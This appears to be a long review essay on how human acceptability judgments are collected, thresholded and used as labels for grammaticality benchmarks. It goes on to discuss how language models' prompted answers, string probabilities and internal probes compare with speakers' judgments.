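Many people in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence, especially in messages and on social media. Linguists call this code-mixing. No academy regulates the mixture, and Hindi words in the Latin alphabet have no official spelling. Kodali and colleagues give three versions of "I conduct research on code-mixing", with the Hindi words in italics here:

- *Main* code-mixing *par* research *karta hoon*.
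- I do *shodhkarya* on code-mixing.
- \**Main* conduct research code-mixing *par*.

They consider the first natural and the third unacceptable. The second has no syntax errors, but it sounds unnatural because it uses the Hindi word for "research" in an otherwise English sentence.

There were too few published judgments of mixed-language sentences to label a dataset with them. Linguists have proposed rules for where a speaker can switch languages, but other linguists have found counterexamples. When researchers asked English-Spanish bilinguals to judge sentences based on two leading theories, the results did not clearly favor either one. Kodali and colleagues therefore had to rely on speakers to label their English-Hindi dataset, Cline, which has 16,642 sentences. A program generated 10,726 of them from pairs of English and Hindi sentences. The other 5,916 came from Twitter, some of which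 were deliberately altered by, for example, deleting or swapping words.

The raters were undergraduates from different parts of India who spoke Hindi as their mother tongue and had studied both languages at school. Three of them rated each sentence from 1 to 5, with instructions not to mark it down for the spelling of Hindi words. All three gave the same rating to only 16% of the generated sentences and 23% of those from Twitter. Random ratings would agree completely 4% of the time, so the students shared some sense of what sounds right. Their highest and lowest ratings were no more than one step apart on 58% of the generated sentences and 65% of the Twitter sentences.

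Kodali and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up the differences between each pair of raters, and excluded sentences with a total above 4 from their main analysis. For three ratings, this means excluding any sentence whose highest and lowest ratings are more than two points apart. The rule removed about 13% of the sentences. Some of these ratings were probably careless, but students from different regions might also disagree this much, since Kodali and colleagues themselves say that judgments of code-mixing vary by region. Their case for learning from disagreement would be stronger if they had analysed these sentences too.

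Averaging also affects the comparison between models and people. On the generated sentences, the best model's predictions were typically off by 0.68 points, while two raters typically differed by 1.05 points, and Kodali and colleagues conclude that the model beat the human baseline. But they compared the model with an average of three ratings and each person with a single other rating, which is harder to predict. If the raters' deviations were independent, a person would differ from the average of three others by about 0.86 points, which would roughly halve the model's lead.

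The students had no official standard to follow, but they did not rely on their intuitions alone. Kodali and colleagues wrote guidelines with examples, tested them on 500 sentences and interviewed annotators about their ratings. Where agreement was low, they held further training sessions to "align their understanding". This probably removed some misunderstandings about the scale, but it may also have taught students from different regions to apply a common standard that the researchers had helped to set.

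## Graded acceptability and the cut into two classes

Most benchmarks need two classes, so a builder who collects ratings, as Kodali and colleagues did, has to decide how high a sentence must score to count as acceptable. The cutoff can change many labels because speakers rate many sentences between good and bad.

### Four ways to collect judgments

| Task | What the speaker does | Main limitation |
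|---|---|---|
| **Yes/no** | Accepts or rejects one sentence | A slightly odd sentence and a hopeless one can both get "no". |
| **Likert scale** | Rates one sentence on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7 | Speakers use the scale in different ways. |
| **Magnitude estimation** | Gives a sentence any positive number, compared with a reference sentence worth 100 | Speakers choose very different ranges of numbers. |
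| **Forced choice** | Chooses the better of two sentences | The choice doesn't show how good either sentence is. |

Magnitude estimation comes from research on perception. If the reference sentence has a score of 100, a sentence that seems twice as good should get 200. Linguists hoped to measure exact ratios of acceptability this way, but people turned out to be unable to judge sentences like this. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, add that such judgments may be impossible, since acceptability has no clear zero point.

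Researchers often standardise ratings to correct for differences in how people use a scale. If speaker *i* gives sentence *j* the rating *x*<sub>ij</sub>, the z-score is:

$$
z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i}{s_i}
$$

Here x̄<sub>i</sub> is the average of all that speaker's ratings and *s*<sub>i</sub> is their standard deviation. Suppose one speaker rates three sentences 5, 6 and 7, and another rates them 1, 3 and 5. The averages are 6 and 3, and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, so both speakers have z-scores of -1, 0 and 1.

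This is the right result if the second speaker is just a harsher marker. But the first speaker may really find all three sentences good, and the z-scores don't show that. A z-score of 0 means only that a sentence is average among those the speaker rated. If a benchmark builder labelled everything below 0 unacceptable, some sentences would fail even in a set of flawless ones.

### How reliable each task is

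Langsford and colleagues tested three of the four tasks on 150 pairs of sentences from the journal sample that Sprouse and colleagues used. They used two versions of forced choice, one with the original pairs and one with random pairs. For each task, 135 people judged a selection of the sentences, spent a few minutes looking for differences between pictures, and then judged the same sentences again. A new group of similar size also did each task.

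The researchers counted how often people chose each sentence in the random pairs. They also used a Thurstone model, which places all the sentences on one scale by assuming that people choose more consistently between sentences that are further apart.

In the table, a result is inconsistent if a method showed a significant difference between the two sentences of an original pair on one occasion but not the other. The last column counts pairs with no significant difference in the first round.

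| Method | Inconsistent, same people | Inconsistent, new people | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likert scale, z-scores** | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| **Magnitude estimation, z-scores** | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| **Magnitude estimation, no z-scores** | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| **Forced choice, original pairs** | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| **Forced choice, random pairs** | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| **Random pairs, Thurstone model** | 12 | 18 | 31 |

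The differences in the first two columns could be due to chance, but those in the last column are too large to be. Forced choice between the original pairs was the most sensitive method. Standardising the ratings made magnitude estimation more reliable, especially with new participants, which suggests that much of its inconsistency came from differences in how participants used numbers.

In 14 of the 150 pairs, however, participants in the forced-choice task significantly preferred the sentence that linguists had marked as worse. No other method produced more than two such results. One of these pairs was "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green". Linguists expected "burnt" to be better, and people agreed when they judged the sentences separately. When they saw the two side by side, they chose "green", perhaps because leaves usually are green. Langsford and colleagues therefore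 recommend testing several pairs for each construction.

Participants gave the Likert ratings with five buttons, while the Thurstone scale came from choices they made without a rating scale. The two methods agreed about as closely as either agreed with itself when new people did the task, so the fixed scale doesn't seem to have distorted judgments. Reliability was close to its maximum at about 13 judgments per sentence. A simple rating scale is therefore a sound and inexpensive choice for a benchmark.

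### Ratings of translated sentences

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, compared a yes/no task with two finer scales. To get sentences with many degrees of oddness, they took 600 from a large collection of British English and used Google Translate to turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back. They then selected 2,500 sentences from the originals and the translations.

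One original sentence ended in "their firepower was deadly" and got an average rating of 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 4. The version translated into Norwegian and back ended in "their firepower fatal" and averaged 2.40. Translation through Japanese produced "for Indian rival, firepower they were fatal", which averaged 1.18.

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged how natural the sentences were. Some chose between "natural" and "unnatural", some used four categories, and others moved a slider from 1 to 100. The average ratings from any two formats correlated at 0.92 or higher. Adding up the roughly 14 yes/no votes for each sentence therefore gives almost the same ranking as averaging finer ratings, provided that the benchmark's builder keeps the votes.

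An average rating near the middle can hide a split between speakers, so Lau and colleagues also looked at individual slider ratings. They compared the ratings of sentences with ratings of how even or odd 21 numbers were and how fat or thin the people in 50 pictures were. People rarely used the middle of the slider for numbers, but often used it for bodies and sentences.

This is good evidence that individual judgments are graded, especially since the researchers had excluded workers who often placed ordinary English sentences below 75 on the slider, which should have made middle ratings rarer. But an experiment published in 1983 found that people sometimes rate one even number as more even than another, so graded answers don't prove that the property itself is graded.

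Machine translation produces errors that linguists rarely study, so Lau and colleagues also tested 100 sentences from a syntax textbook, half of them starred. The starred sentences mostly scored low and the others high, but ratings were spread out within each group, and some unstarred sentences scored below some starred ones. The researchers found the same pattern in a set of 133 textbook sentences from which they had removed examples with an odd meaning. This filter was rough because the five trained judges often disagreed about which sentences were odd.

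### From probability to acceptability

A language model also produces graded numbers, but Lau and colleagues show that string probability can't simply replace acceptability. Suppose a sentence counted as grammatical whenever its probability was at least 0.01. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences could qualify. A lower threshold above zero could admit more, but still only a finite number, and a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences.

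Lau and colleagues tried several ways to correct string probability for length and rare words, including the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein had introduced for another task:

$$
\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}
$$

*P*<sub>m</sub>(*S*) is the probability that the model gives sentence *S*, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. *P*<sub>u</sub>(*S*) is the probability *S* would have if it depended only on how common each word is. SLOR therefore measures how much more probable the words are in this order and combination than their frequencies alone would predict.

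If "I saw a cat" has a log *P*<sub>m</sub> of -16 and a log *P*<sub>u</sub> of -24 (invented values), its SLOR is (-16 + 24) / 4 = 2. "Yak" is a rarer word than "cat", so the values for "I saw a yak" might be -21 and -29. The second sentence's probability under the model is then about 150 times lower, but its SLOR is also 2.

The researchers' best model for the translated sentences was a neural network trained on about 100 million words. Its SLOR scores correlated at 0.53 with the average ratings, compared with 0.32 for uncorrected log probabilities. A single person's ratings correlated at about 0.67 with the average of the others. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, later models reached 0.70 to 0.74 with a formula that corrects only for length.

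On the filtered textbook sentences, the same network's SLOR scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.23. Simpler models that process two to four words at a time did better, at up to 0.37. Lau and colleagues suggest this is because linguists' examples are short and usually have a single fault in one place. These examples are also the most like the sentences in grammaticality benchmarks, so the stronger results on translated sentences may not carry over to those benchmarks.

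### Is grammar graded too?

Linguists agree that acceptability is graded but disagree about whether grammar is. Lau and colleagues argue that knowledge of grammar can be probabilistic. Their models predict graded judgments fairly well, and judgments are the main evidence for any theory of grammar. A binary grammar can't predict graded judgments alone, because it puts every sentence into one of two classes. It also needs a theory of how memory, frequency and plausibility affect ratings, and in 2016 nobody had a precise one that covered a wide range of sentences.

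Lau and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule out a binary grammar. They also say that their models don't separate syntax from meaning. The models may therefore predict ratings by capturing the same mixture of influences that defenders of a binary grammar use to explain graded ratings, which weakens the support that these predictions give to a graded grammar.

In *Grammatical rules are discrete, not weighted, and not vulnerable*, the linguist Hubert Haider (2019) defends a binary grammar. He considers that a grammaticality of 0.683 could mean that 683 out of 1,000 people accepted a sentence, or that one person chose that form in 683 out of 1,000 cases. These are facts about behaviour, and neither makes the sentence 68.3% grammatical.

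Haider's best evidence comes from German phrases in which two rules conflict. An adjective before a noun takes an ending and has to come directly before the noun or another adjective. But "genug" ("enough") has to follow its adjective, which separates the adjective from the noun. Some speakers put the ending on "genug" instead, as in "einen groß genugen gemeinsamen Nenner" ("a big enough common denominator"), which appeared on a newspaper's website. Haider says that people tend to accept such phrases, even though they break a rule, because the alternatives are worse.

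A similar conflict arises in the German for "without having been able to solve the problem". One rule moves the verb "haben" ("have") forward, and another keeps "zu" ("to") at the end, although "zu" belongs with "haben". In several tests, more than a third of first-year linguistics students could not produce "haben beseitigen zu können", the version that prescriptive grammarians recommend. Haider considers this version ungrammatical too, because "zu" is attached to the wrong verb. A language authority would therefore label it acceptable and Haider would label it ungrammatical, both without using speakers' ratings.

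Two grammatical sentences can also differ in how often people use them. German speakers can say "Hier lässt sich der Sommer gut verbringen" ("The summer can be spent well here") or use a version with "es" ("it") and "den Sommer". In a search of news sites, Haider found 4,680 hits for the opening words of the first version and 270 for those of the second. He expects people to rate the rarer version lower, but he doesn't report ratings to confirm this.

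Lau and colleagues would ask for a way to identify a grammatical violation that doesn't depend on ratings. Without one, a linguist can attribute any inconvenient rating to memory or frequency, and no experiment can test the grammar. Haider can offer one for "genug", because linguists can observe both of the conflicting rules in other sentences. Linguists would need to do similar work for thousands of other sentences with middling ratings.

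### Sentences rated in between

In the study of 50 starred and 50 unmarked journal sentences, 43 of the 100 had an average rating between 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale. *Semantic Influences on Syntactic Acceptability Ratings* (Juzek and Häussler, 2019) reports that journal authors had starred 77% of these, or about 33 sentences. About two thirds of all the starred sentences therefore received middle ratings. The journal authors all used at least three grades, so they could have marked these sentences "?" instead.

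A binary grammar has difficulty explaining why ungrammatical sentences get average ratings in the middle of the scale. Memory problems and implausible content explain why people rate a grammatical sentence low, but something would have to raise the ratings of ungrammatical ones. The middle averages don't come only from disagreement, because most participants also gave individual ratings in the middle.

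Juzek and Häussler tested whether a plausible meaning could make an ungrammatical sentence seem better. They asked 37 speakers of British English to rate sentences such as "My sister Jane is married to a lawyer". Other versions replaced "lawyer" with "bachelor", replaced "is" with "are", or made both changes. The researchers told participants not to worry about meaning, but contradictions and other oddities of meaning still lowered the average rating of grammatical sentences from 5.85 to 4.58. A plausible meaning did not raise the ratings of ungrammatical sentences.

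Plausibility can therefore explain some middle ratings of grammatical sentences, but the experiment does not explain those of the 33 starred sentences. Agreement errors are easy to notice, though, so a plausible meaning might still raise the rating of a sentence with a subtler error.

Vogel, in *Medium range acceptability and its sources*, suggests looking at the distribution of ratings when a construction's average is middling. The grammar may disfavour the construction, it may carry a social stigma, the language may be changing, or someone may be using grammar creatively. The distribution might show which of these explains the average, as the two groups of speakers did for auxiliary "tun".

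Benchmark builders cannot derive the cutoff on a rating scale from either theory. If grammar is graded, there is no natural boundary, and even if it is binary, other influences on ratings can put grammatical sentences below the cutoff and ungrammatical ones above it.

### What a cut does to the labels

*FrameBench* shows how much can depend on one decision. It tests whether a model understands which situation a verb describes, such as whether someone who "left the bank" walked out of the building or quit a job there. It is not a grammar benchmark, but Yano and Sasano (2026), in *FrameBench*, used acceptability judgments to filter its machine-written sentences. Three native speakers of English labelled the sentences "Natural", "Acceptable" or "Unacceptable":

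| Annotator | Natural | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Natural or Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 83.8% | 14.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| **2** | 91.4% | 8.3% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| **3** | 82.6% | 16.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Yano and Sasano counted only "Natural" as positive, which reduced the first annotator's share of positive judgments from 98.7% to 83.8%. They wanted a strict standard of naturalness, and also counting "Acceptable" as positive would have put almost everything in one class. These are good reasons for a filter, but the strict cut counts a judgment of "Acceptable" as a judgment that the sentence is unacceptable.

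The cut also affected how much the annotators seemed to agree. With the strict cut, all three gave the same answer for about 68% of the sentence pairs. They would have agreed on about 62% if they had answered independently with the same shares of positive answers. With the looser cut, they would have agreed on at least 97%, but only because they almost never chose "Unacceptable".

An item stayed in the benchmark if at least two annotators answered its question correctly and at least two found it acceptable. Of the 688 English items that passed on correctness, 89 failed on acceptability. Most of these would have stayed under the looser cut.

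An invented example shows the effect on a model's score. Here are the average ratings of ten sentences on a seven-point scale, with a tick for each sentence that counts as acceptable:

| Sentence | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rating** | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| **Cut at 4** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
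| **Cut at 5** | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |

Suppose one model accepts A to G and a stricter model accepts only A to D. With the cut at 4, the first model has an accuracy of 100% and an MCC of 1, while the stricter one has 70% and about 0.53. With the cut at 5, the scores are swapped, so which model ranks higher depends on the threshold the benchmark's builder chose.

A cut at 4 also gives G the same label as A, although G's rating is closer to H's. G's label is also unstable. If its true average is 4.2 and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average rating from a panel of ten people would fall below 4 about one time in three.

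A builder can avoid these problems by leaving out the middle of the scale, much as CoLA's builders dropped sentences marked "?". However, removing the 43 middle sentences from the 100 journal sentences would leave about 40 unmarked and 17 starred ones, raising the acceptable share from 50% to about 70%. Only the clearest cases would remain, so a model's errors on the sentences in between would not affect its score.

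### Keeping both labels and ratings

Minimal pairs don't require a cut into two classes, and they make it easier to control for length and word frequency. For *BLiMP-NL*, Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025) built 8,400 Dutch pairs. Both sentences in a pair have the same words at the point where the error becomes apparent, so a model can't choose correctly just because one of those words is more common.

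The benchmark covers 84 contrasts, nearly all from a seven-volume description of Dutch syntax. The researchers wrote ten pairs for each contrast, had GPT-3.5 Turbo draft 90 more, and checked and corrected the drafts by hand. Each pair has a binary label based on linguistic theory.

Suijkerbuijk and colleagues also collected ratings from 1 to 7 for nine of the ten handwritten pairs in each contrast. At least 30 people took part for each pair, with about 20 rating the grammatical sentence and about 10 the ungrammatical one. Nobody saw both sentences of a pair. The researchers asked participants to imagine a native speaker they knew well, such as a close friend, saying the sentence, and then to rate how good it sounded.

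The researchers grouped the contrasts into 22 phenomena. In each one, people rated the grammatical sentences significantly higher on average, so the ratings support the direction of the labels. But the averages ranged across phenomena from about 2 to 6 for ungrammatical sentences and from about 4 to 7 for grammatical ones. A single cut low enough to include the grammatical sentences from every phenomenon would also include the ungrammatical sentences from some.

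The difference in ratings was smallest for questions such as "Welke boeken heeft Joris zonder ze echt goed te bekijken opgeborgen?" ("Which books did Joris put away without really looking at them properly?"). The sentence is labelled ungrammatical without "ze" ("them"), but people rated the two versions almost equally. Raters agreed poorly on some contrasts, but their ratings mostly had a single peak, so they seem to have differed over how good a sentence was rather than splitting into opposing groups.

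A score based only on pairs doesn't record how much the two sentences differ in acceptability. If the sentences in one pair average 6.5 and 6.0, and those in another average 6.5 and 1.5, a model gets the same credit for each pair. Seeing two sentences together can also create a preference that disappears when people see them separately, as with the burnt and green leaves. Collecting ratings from people who see only one sentence of each pair avoids that problem.

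Suijkerbuijk and colleagues tested 12 language models and a simple baseline that looks at sequences of up to five words. They measured success against both the labels and people's ratings. A model can outperform people on the labels by following linguistic theory more consistently than they do. Success on the ratings requires its scores to correlate with people's judgments, including those of sentences in the middle of the scale.

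### Ratings change with context

Most benchmarks present sentences in isolation, but people usually encounter them in context. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes experiments by Bernardy, Lau and colleagues in which people rated sentences from 1 to 4 after reading other text. Sentences rated low in isolation were rated higher after other text, and those rated high were rated lower, whether or not the text was relevant to the sentence.

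The researchers propose two causes. Reading the text leaves less attention for the sentence, which moves all ratings towards the middle. A relevant text also makes a faulty sentence easier to understand, which raises low ratings further. The second cause would explain why relevant texts raised low ratings more, and lowered high ratings less, than irrelevant texts did.

A threshold chosen for isolated sentences may therefore be wrong for sentences in context. If a sentence averages 3.6 alone and 3.4 after a paragraph of text, the added context changes its label under a cut at 3.5, even though speakers' grammar is the same. If benchmark builders add a situation to the question, as the French experiments suggest, they should set the threshold using ratings collected with that situation.

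In 2026 Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures instead of text. People rated sentences alone, with a relevant picture or with an irrelevant one. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that the pictures hardly moved people's ratings towards the middle, but did move those of models that can process images. Without a picture, the best model's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's.

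Jang and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when judging a sentence, while a model includes it in everything it processes afterwards. The two experiments used different materials, so researchers could test this explanation by having the same people judge the same sentences after text and after pictures. Until then, a benchmark with pictures should also include ratings made without them, so that users can tell whether a model's score reflects its judgment of the sentence or its response to the picture.

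## What a model's score shows under each kind of label

A benchmark score measures how closely a model's answers match the gold labels, so speakers' judgments affect the score only through those labels. When a label differs from most speakers' judgment, a model loses credit for agreeing with them.

### The ceiling on agreement with speakers

Suppose a benchmark's labels differ from the majority judgments of speakers on a share *d* of the items. A model that always agrees with the majority will score 1 − *d*, because it gets only those items wrong.

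Now suppose that another model has a higher score, *s*. It misses a share 1 − *s* of the labels. Even if all these misses are on disputed items, it still follows the label against the speakers on *d* − (1 − *s*) of the items. If all the misses are on undisputed items instead, the model contradicts speakers on those items as well as on every disputed one. The share of items on which it contradicts speakers, *c*, therefore has these limits:

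$$
d-(1-s) \;\le\; c \;\le\; d+(1-s)
$$

The five linguistics students who checked CoLA contradicted 13% of its labels, so a model that always agreed with their majority would score 87%. A model that scores 95% differs from only 5% of the labels, so it must disagree with the students' majority on at least 8% of the sentences, and may do so on as many as 18%. Of two models that score 87%, one might agree with the majority on every sentence and the other on only 74%.

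When a model outscores the speakers' majority, the difference between their scores is the lower limit on how often the model contradicts that majority.

The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers, so on a disputed item the model has to side with either the label or the speakers.
- The value of *d* is right for the items in the test. Sampling error alone could put CoLA's figure anywhere from 8% to 18%, so the minimum of 8% could be anything from 3% to 13%.
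- The people who voted represent the speakers in question, and another panel would reach the same majority.
- The model and the speakers answered the same question.

On JCoLA, the best model matched 86.4% of the textbook labels, while the workers' majority judgment matched 79.5% in a sample. If the sample was typical, the model contradicted the majority on at least about 7% of the sentences.

A trained classifier such as JCoLA's can exceed the ceiling by learning its labellers' consistent habits, though not their random misprints. A high score then shows that the labels follow a pattern the model can learn, which may come from the language or from the labellers.

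### Asking a model whether a sentence is correct

A model can be asked directly whether a sentence is grammatical, without any training labels, but the wording of the question can favour one kind of norm. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were "grammatically correct in English". They tested 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions, and put each sentence to each model ten times between November 2022 and February 2023.

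In Dentella and colleagues' study, the models matched 57.2% of the labels, barely better than guessing. They answered "yes" 74.7% of the time and often changed their answer when asked again. Eighty native speakers who were asked the same question did far better on the ungrammatical sentences. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

Their paper contains two ideas of what a label records. They say that models can be informative only about grammaticality, which they link to the official rule, because models lack the social motives that shape what people find acceptable. But they also note that researchers often tell human participants to judge by their own usage and ignore prescriptive rules. One test sentence, about a child "who the lawnmower had startled", is labelled "grammatical", although they concede that many sticklers would insist on "whom". A model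 that answers "no" may have failed to understand the sentence or applied the schoolbook rule.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that people's judgments also cast doubt on some of the labels. Sentences with "themselves" as a singular pronoun were labelled ungrammatical, but participants split into one group that followed the labels and another that accepted every sentence. Participants also accepted 43% of sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which were labelled ungrammatical too. Dentella and colleagues had attributed most human errors to tiredness and other limits on performance. Real differences between speakers better explain the two distinct groups, although only ten people judged each construction.

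Hu and colleagues then gave four models the exact instructions that the participants had seen, including the two permitted answers. The two older models stayed close to chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored the participants. This marked improvement suggests that the original prompt had hidden some of what the newer models could do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the general problem that a test can make extra demands that hide the ability it is meant to measure.

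By the ceiling argument, however, GPT-4 could outscore the participants only by disagreeing with them on some sentences. Its score is evidence that it applied the rules behind the labels better than the average participant did, but weaker evidence that it judged sentences as the participants did.

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, also objected to how Hu and colleagues had counted the answers. The models were supposed to reply "C" for correct or "N" for not correct. One reply was "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as right. The objection is fair, but one example doesn't show how much such replies affected the scores. Hu and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can recount the answers.

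### ChatGPT compared with linguists and lay speakers

Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested one model against both groups. They used the random sample of journal sentences that Sprouse and colleagues had already put to 936 people. With duplicates removed, the sample had 148 contrasts and 2,355 sentences. They ran every item 50 times, in separate conversations, on the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT.

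The next table shows the correlation between ChatGPT's answers and those of lay speakers, and the share of contrasts on which ChatGPT and lay speakers each significantly preferred the sentence linguists prefer. The shares come from a test that allows for differences between individual sentences. With simpler tests, ChatGPT's agreement with linguists was about 90% or higher on both rating tasks.

| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and lay speakers | ChatGPT agrees with linguists | Lay speakers agree with linguists |
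|---|---|---|---|
| **Rating against a reference sentence** | 0.69 | 73% | 86% |
| **Rating from 1 to 7** | 0.72 | 75% | 87% |
| **Choosing the better sentence** | 0.39 | 89% | 91% |

In the choice task, ChatGPT and lay speakers agreed with linguists almost equally often, but they didn't necessarily agree with each other. ChatGPT failed to match the linguists' judgments on 17 contrasts, and lay speakers failed to on 13. Depending on how much these sets overlap, the two may have differed on as few as four contrasts or as many as 30.

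The low correlation of 0.39 suggests that people and ChatGPT did differ. Qiu and colleagues explain that ratings correlate well if both rank bad sentences below good ones, while the choice task depends on their preference within each pair. In one pair, more than 90% of people chose "They knew and we saw that Mark would skip work", while more than 90% of ChatGPT's answers favoured the version without "that". Most readers would probably find both natural. ChatGPT also preferred "The teacher spoke together after class" to "The teacher and principal spoke together after class", which is harder to defend.

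The percentages for ChatGPT and for people also mean different things. When 80% of people choose a sentence, one speaker in five disagrees with the rest, whereas when 80% of ChatGPT's answers favour it, the same model gave a different answer in ten of 50 conversations. The correlation therefore compares disagreement among speakers with inconsistency in one model.

The researchers prompted ChatGPT to "serve as a linguist". This instruction may have raised its agreement with linguists and lowered its agreement with lay speakers. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a prompt to answer as an ordinary speaker.

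### When probability works and when it fails

A researcher who uses string probability doesn't have to ask the model a question. In their reply, Hu and colleagues wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the grammatical feature under test. The models that had done badly on direct questions assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability in nearly every pair. The exception was sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, on which people had scored only 47.1%.

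People's acceptance of a sentence also rose with its probability relative to its partner. For the two older models, the correlations between acceptance and surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability, were -0.74 and -0.67. These correlations are the best support for the claim that the models' judgments align with people's, because they don't depend on the disputed labels.

Leivada and colleagues replied that people can judge a sentence on its own, without comparing it to another. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some threshold should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best threshold they found classified only 58% of sentences correctly for one model and 60% for the other. In the review *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) gives more weight to the results on sentence pairs and writes that the original negative findings "should be strongly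 qualified".

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, offer a theory that explains both results. They treat a sentence as the product of a message and a process that puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with an error. Their main assumptions are:

- Each message has exactly one grammatical form.
- Errors are rare, and about equally likely whatever the message.
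- An error usually produces a string close to the intended sentence.
- An ungrammatical string is not surrounded by sentences with far more probable messages.

If *s* is the grammatical sentence for message *m*, and *s*′ is the same sentence with one error, then approximately:

$$
\log P(s) \approx \log P(m)
$$

$$
\log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A
$$

Here *ε* is the probability of an error and *A* is treated as a constant. Subtracting the second line from the first removes the message and leaves only the effect of the error, which is why comparisons within a pair can work.

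Suppose that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. With invented values for a common message and a rare one, the probabilities are:

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | 10<sup>-10</sup> | 10<sup>-13</sup> |
| **Rare** | 10<sup>-16</sup> | 10<sup>-19</sup> |

In each row, the grammatical sentence is more probable than the ungrammatical one. But the ungrammatical sentence about the common message is 1,000 times more probable than the grammatical sentence about the rare one, so no probability threshold can separate the two classes. A real example comes from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. People seldom write about several moons, and the model gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge".

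Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model released in 2024.

| Prediction | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together. | Five benchmarks in English and Chinese | Strong positive correlation, generally weaker where the two sentences differed more in meaning |
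| Larger differences in probability go with larger differences in human ratings. | English pairs from journal articles and Chinese pairs from a textbook | Positive correlation in both languages. It weakened as meanings diverged in English, but not clearly in Chinese. |
| Probability may separate unpaired sentences poorly. | Five English datasets | AUC no higher than 0.75, compared with about 80% accuracy on pairs |

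AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The researchers tried five scoring formulas, including SLOR, and none separated the sentences well.

The third prediction is the weakest test of the theory, because it is only that separation may be poor. The second is the most useful for interpreting benchmarks, because testing it involves comparing models with people's ratings of individual sentences. Before testing it, the researchers removed the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most, because the theory applies only to sentences with similar meanings. One original pair matched a sentence about bruised apples with one about a submarine.

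In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and compared the effect of a grammatical error with the effects of rarer wording, odd meaning and oddness in context. They concluded that differences in probability alone can't show what a model knows about syntax. Hu and colleagues' theory leads to a similar warning, because a change of meaning changes the message and its probability. The two groups still disagree about well-matched pairs, which Hu and colleagues consider good evidence.

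### Two forms that people both use

The theory also affects normative labels. It requires one grammatical form per message, but "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of form as part of the message, so the two sentences count as different messages.

The French pair with and without "ne" fits this description. If French speakers regularly write both forms, neither is an error in the theory's sense, and the difference in probability reflects how often writers choose each one. But the language office labels one right and the other wrong.

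A model trained mostly on edited text will prefer the version with "ne" and gain a point, while one trained mostly on chat messages may prefer the other version and lose a point, even though both may have learned equally well which forms French allows. On pairs like this, string probability is evidence about the usage in a model's training text, so the score depends on how closely that usage matches the codified norm.

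### Reading grammaticality from a model's internal states

Even if a string's probability depends on meaning and frequency as well as grammar, the model may still represent grammar separately before it calculates that probability. Researchers look for such a representation with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained its probes without human labels, because probes trained on small labelled datasets might learn the peculiarities of those datasets. The researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained the probes to distinguish the damaged sentences from the originals, then tested them on existing benchmarks.

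The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. The probe was trained only on English. String probability here means the average log probability per token.

| Benchmark | Measure | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BLiMP (English)** | Accuracy on pairs | 75% | 88% |
| **BLiMP (English)** | AUC, unpaired | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **BLiMP-NL (Dutch)** | Accuracy on pairs | 86% | 84% |
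| **ScaLA (Swedish)** | AUC | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| **ItaCoLA (Italian)** | AUC | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| **JCoLA (Japanese)** | AUC | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| **RuCoLA (Russian)** | AUC | 0.47 | 0.65 |

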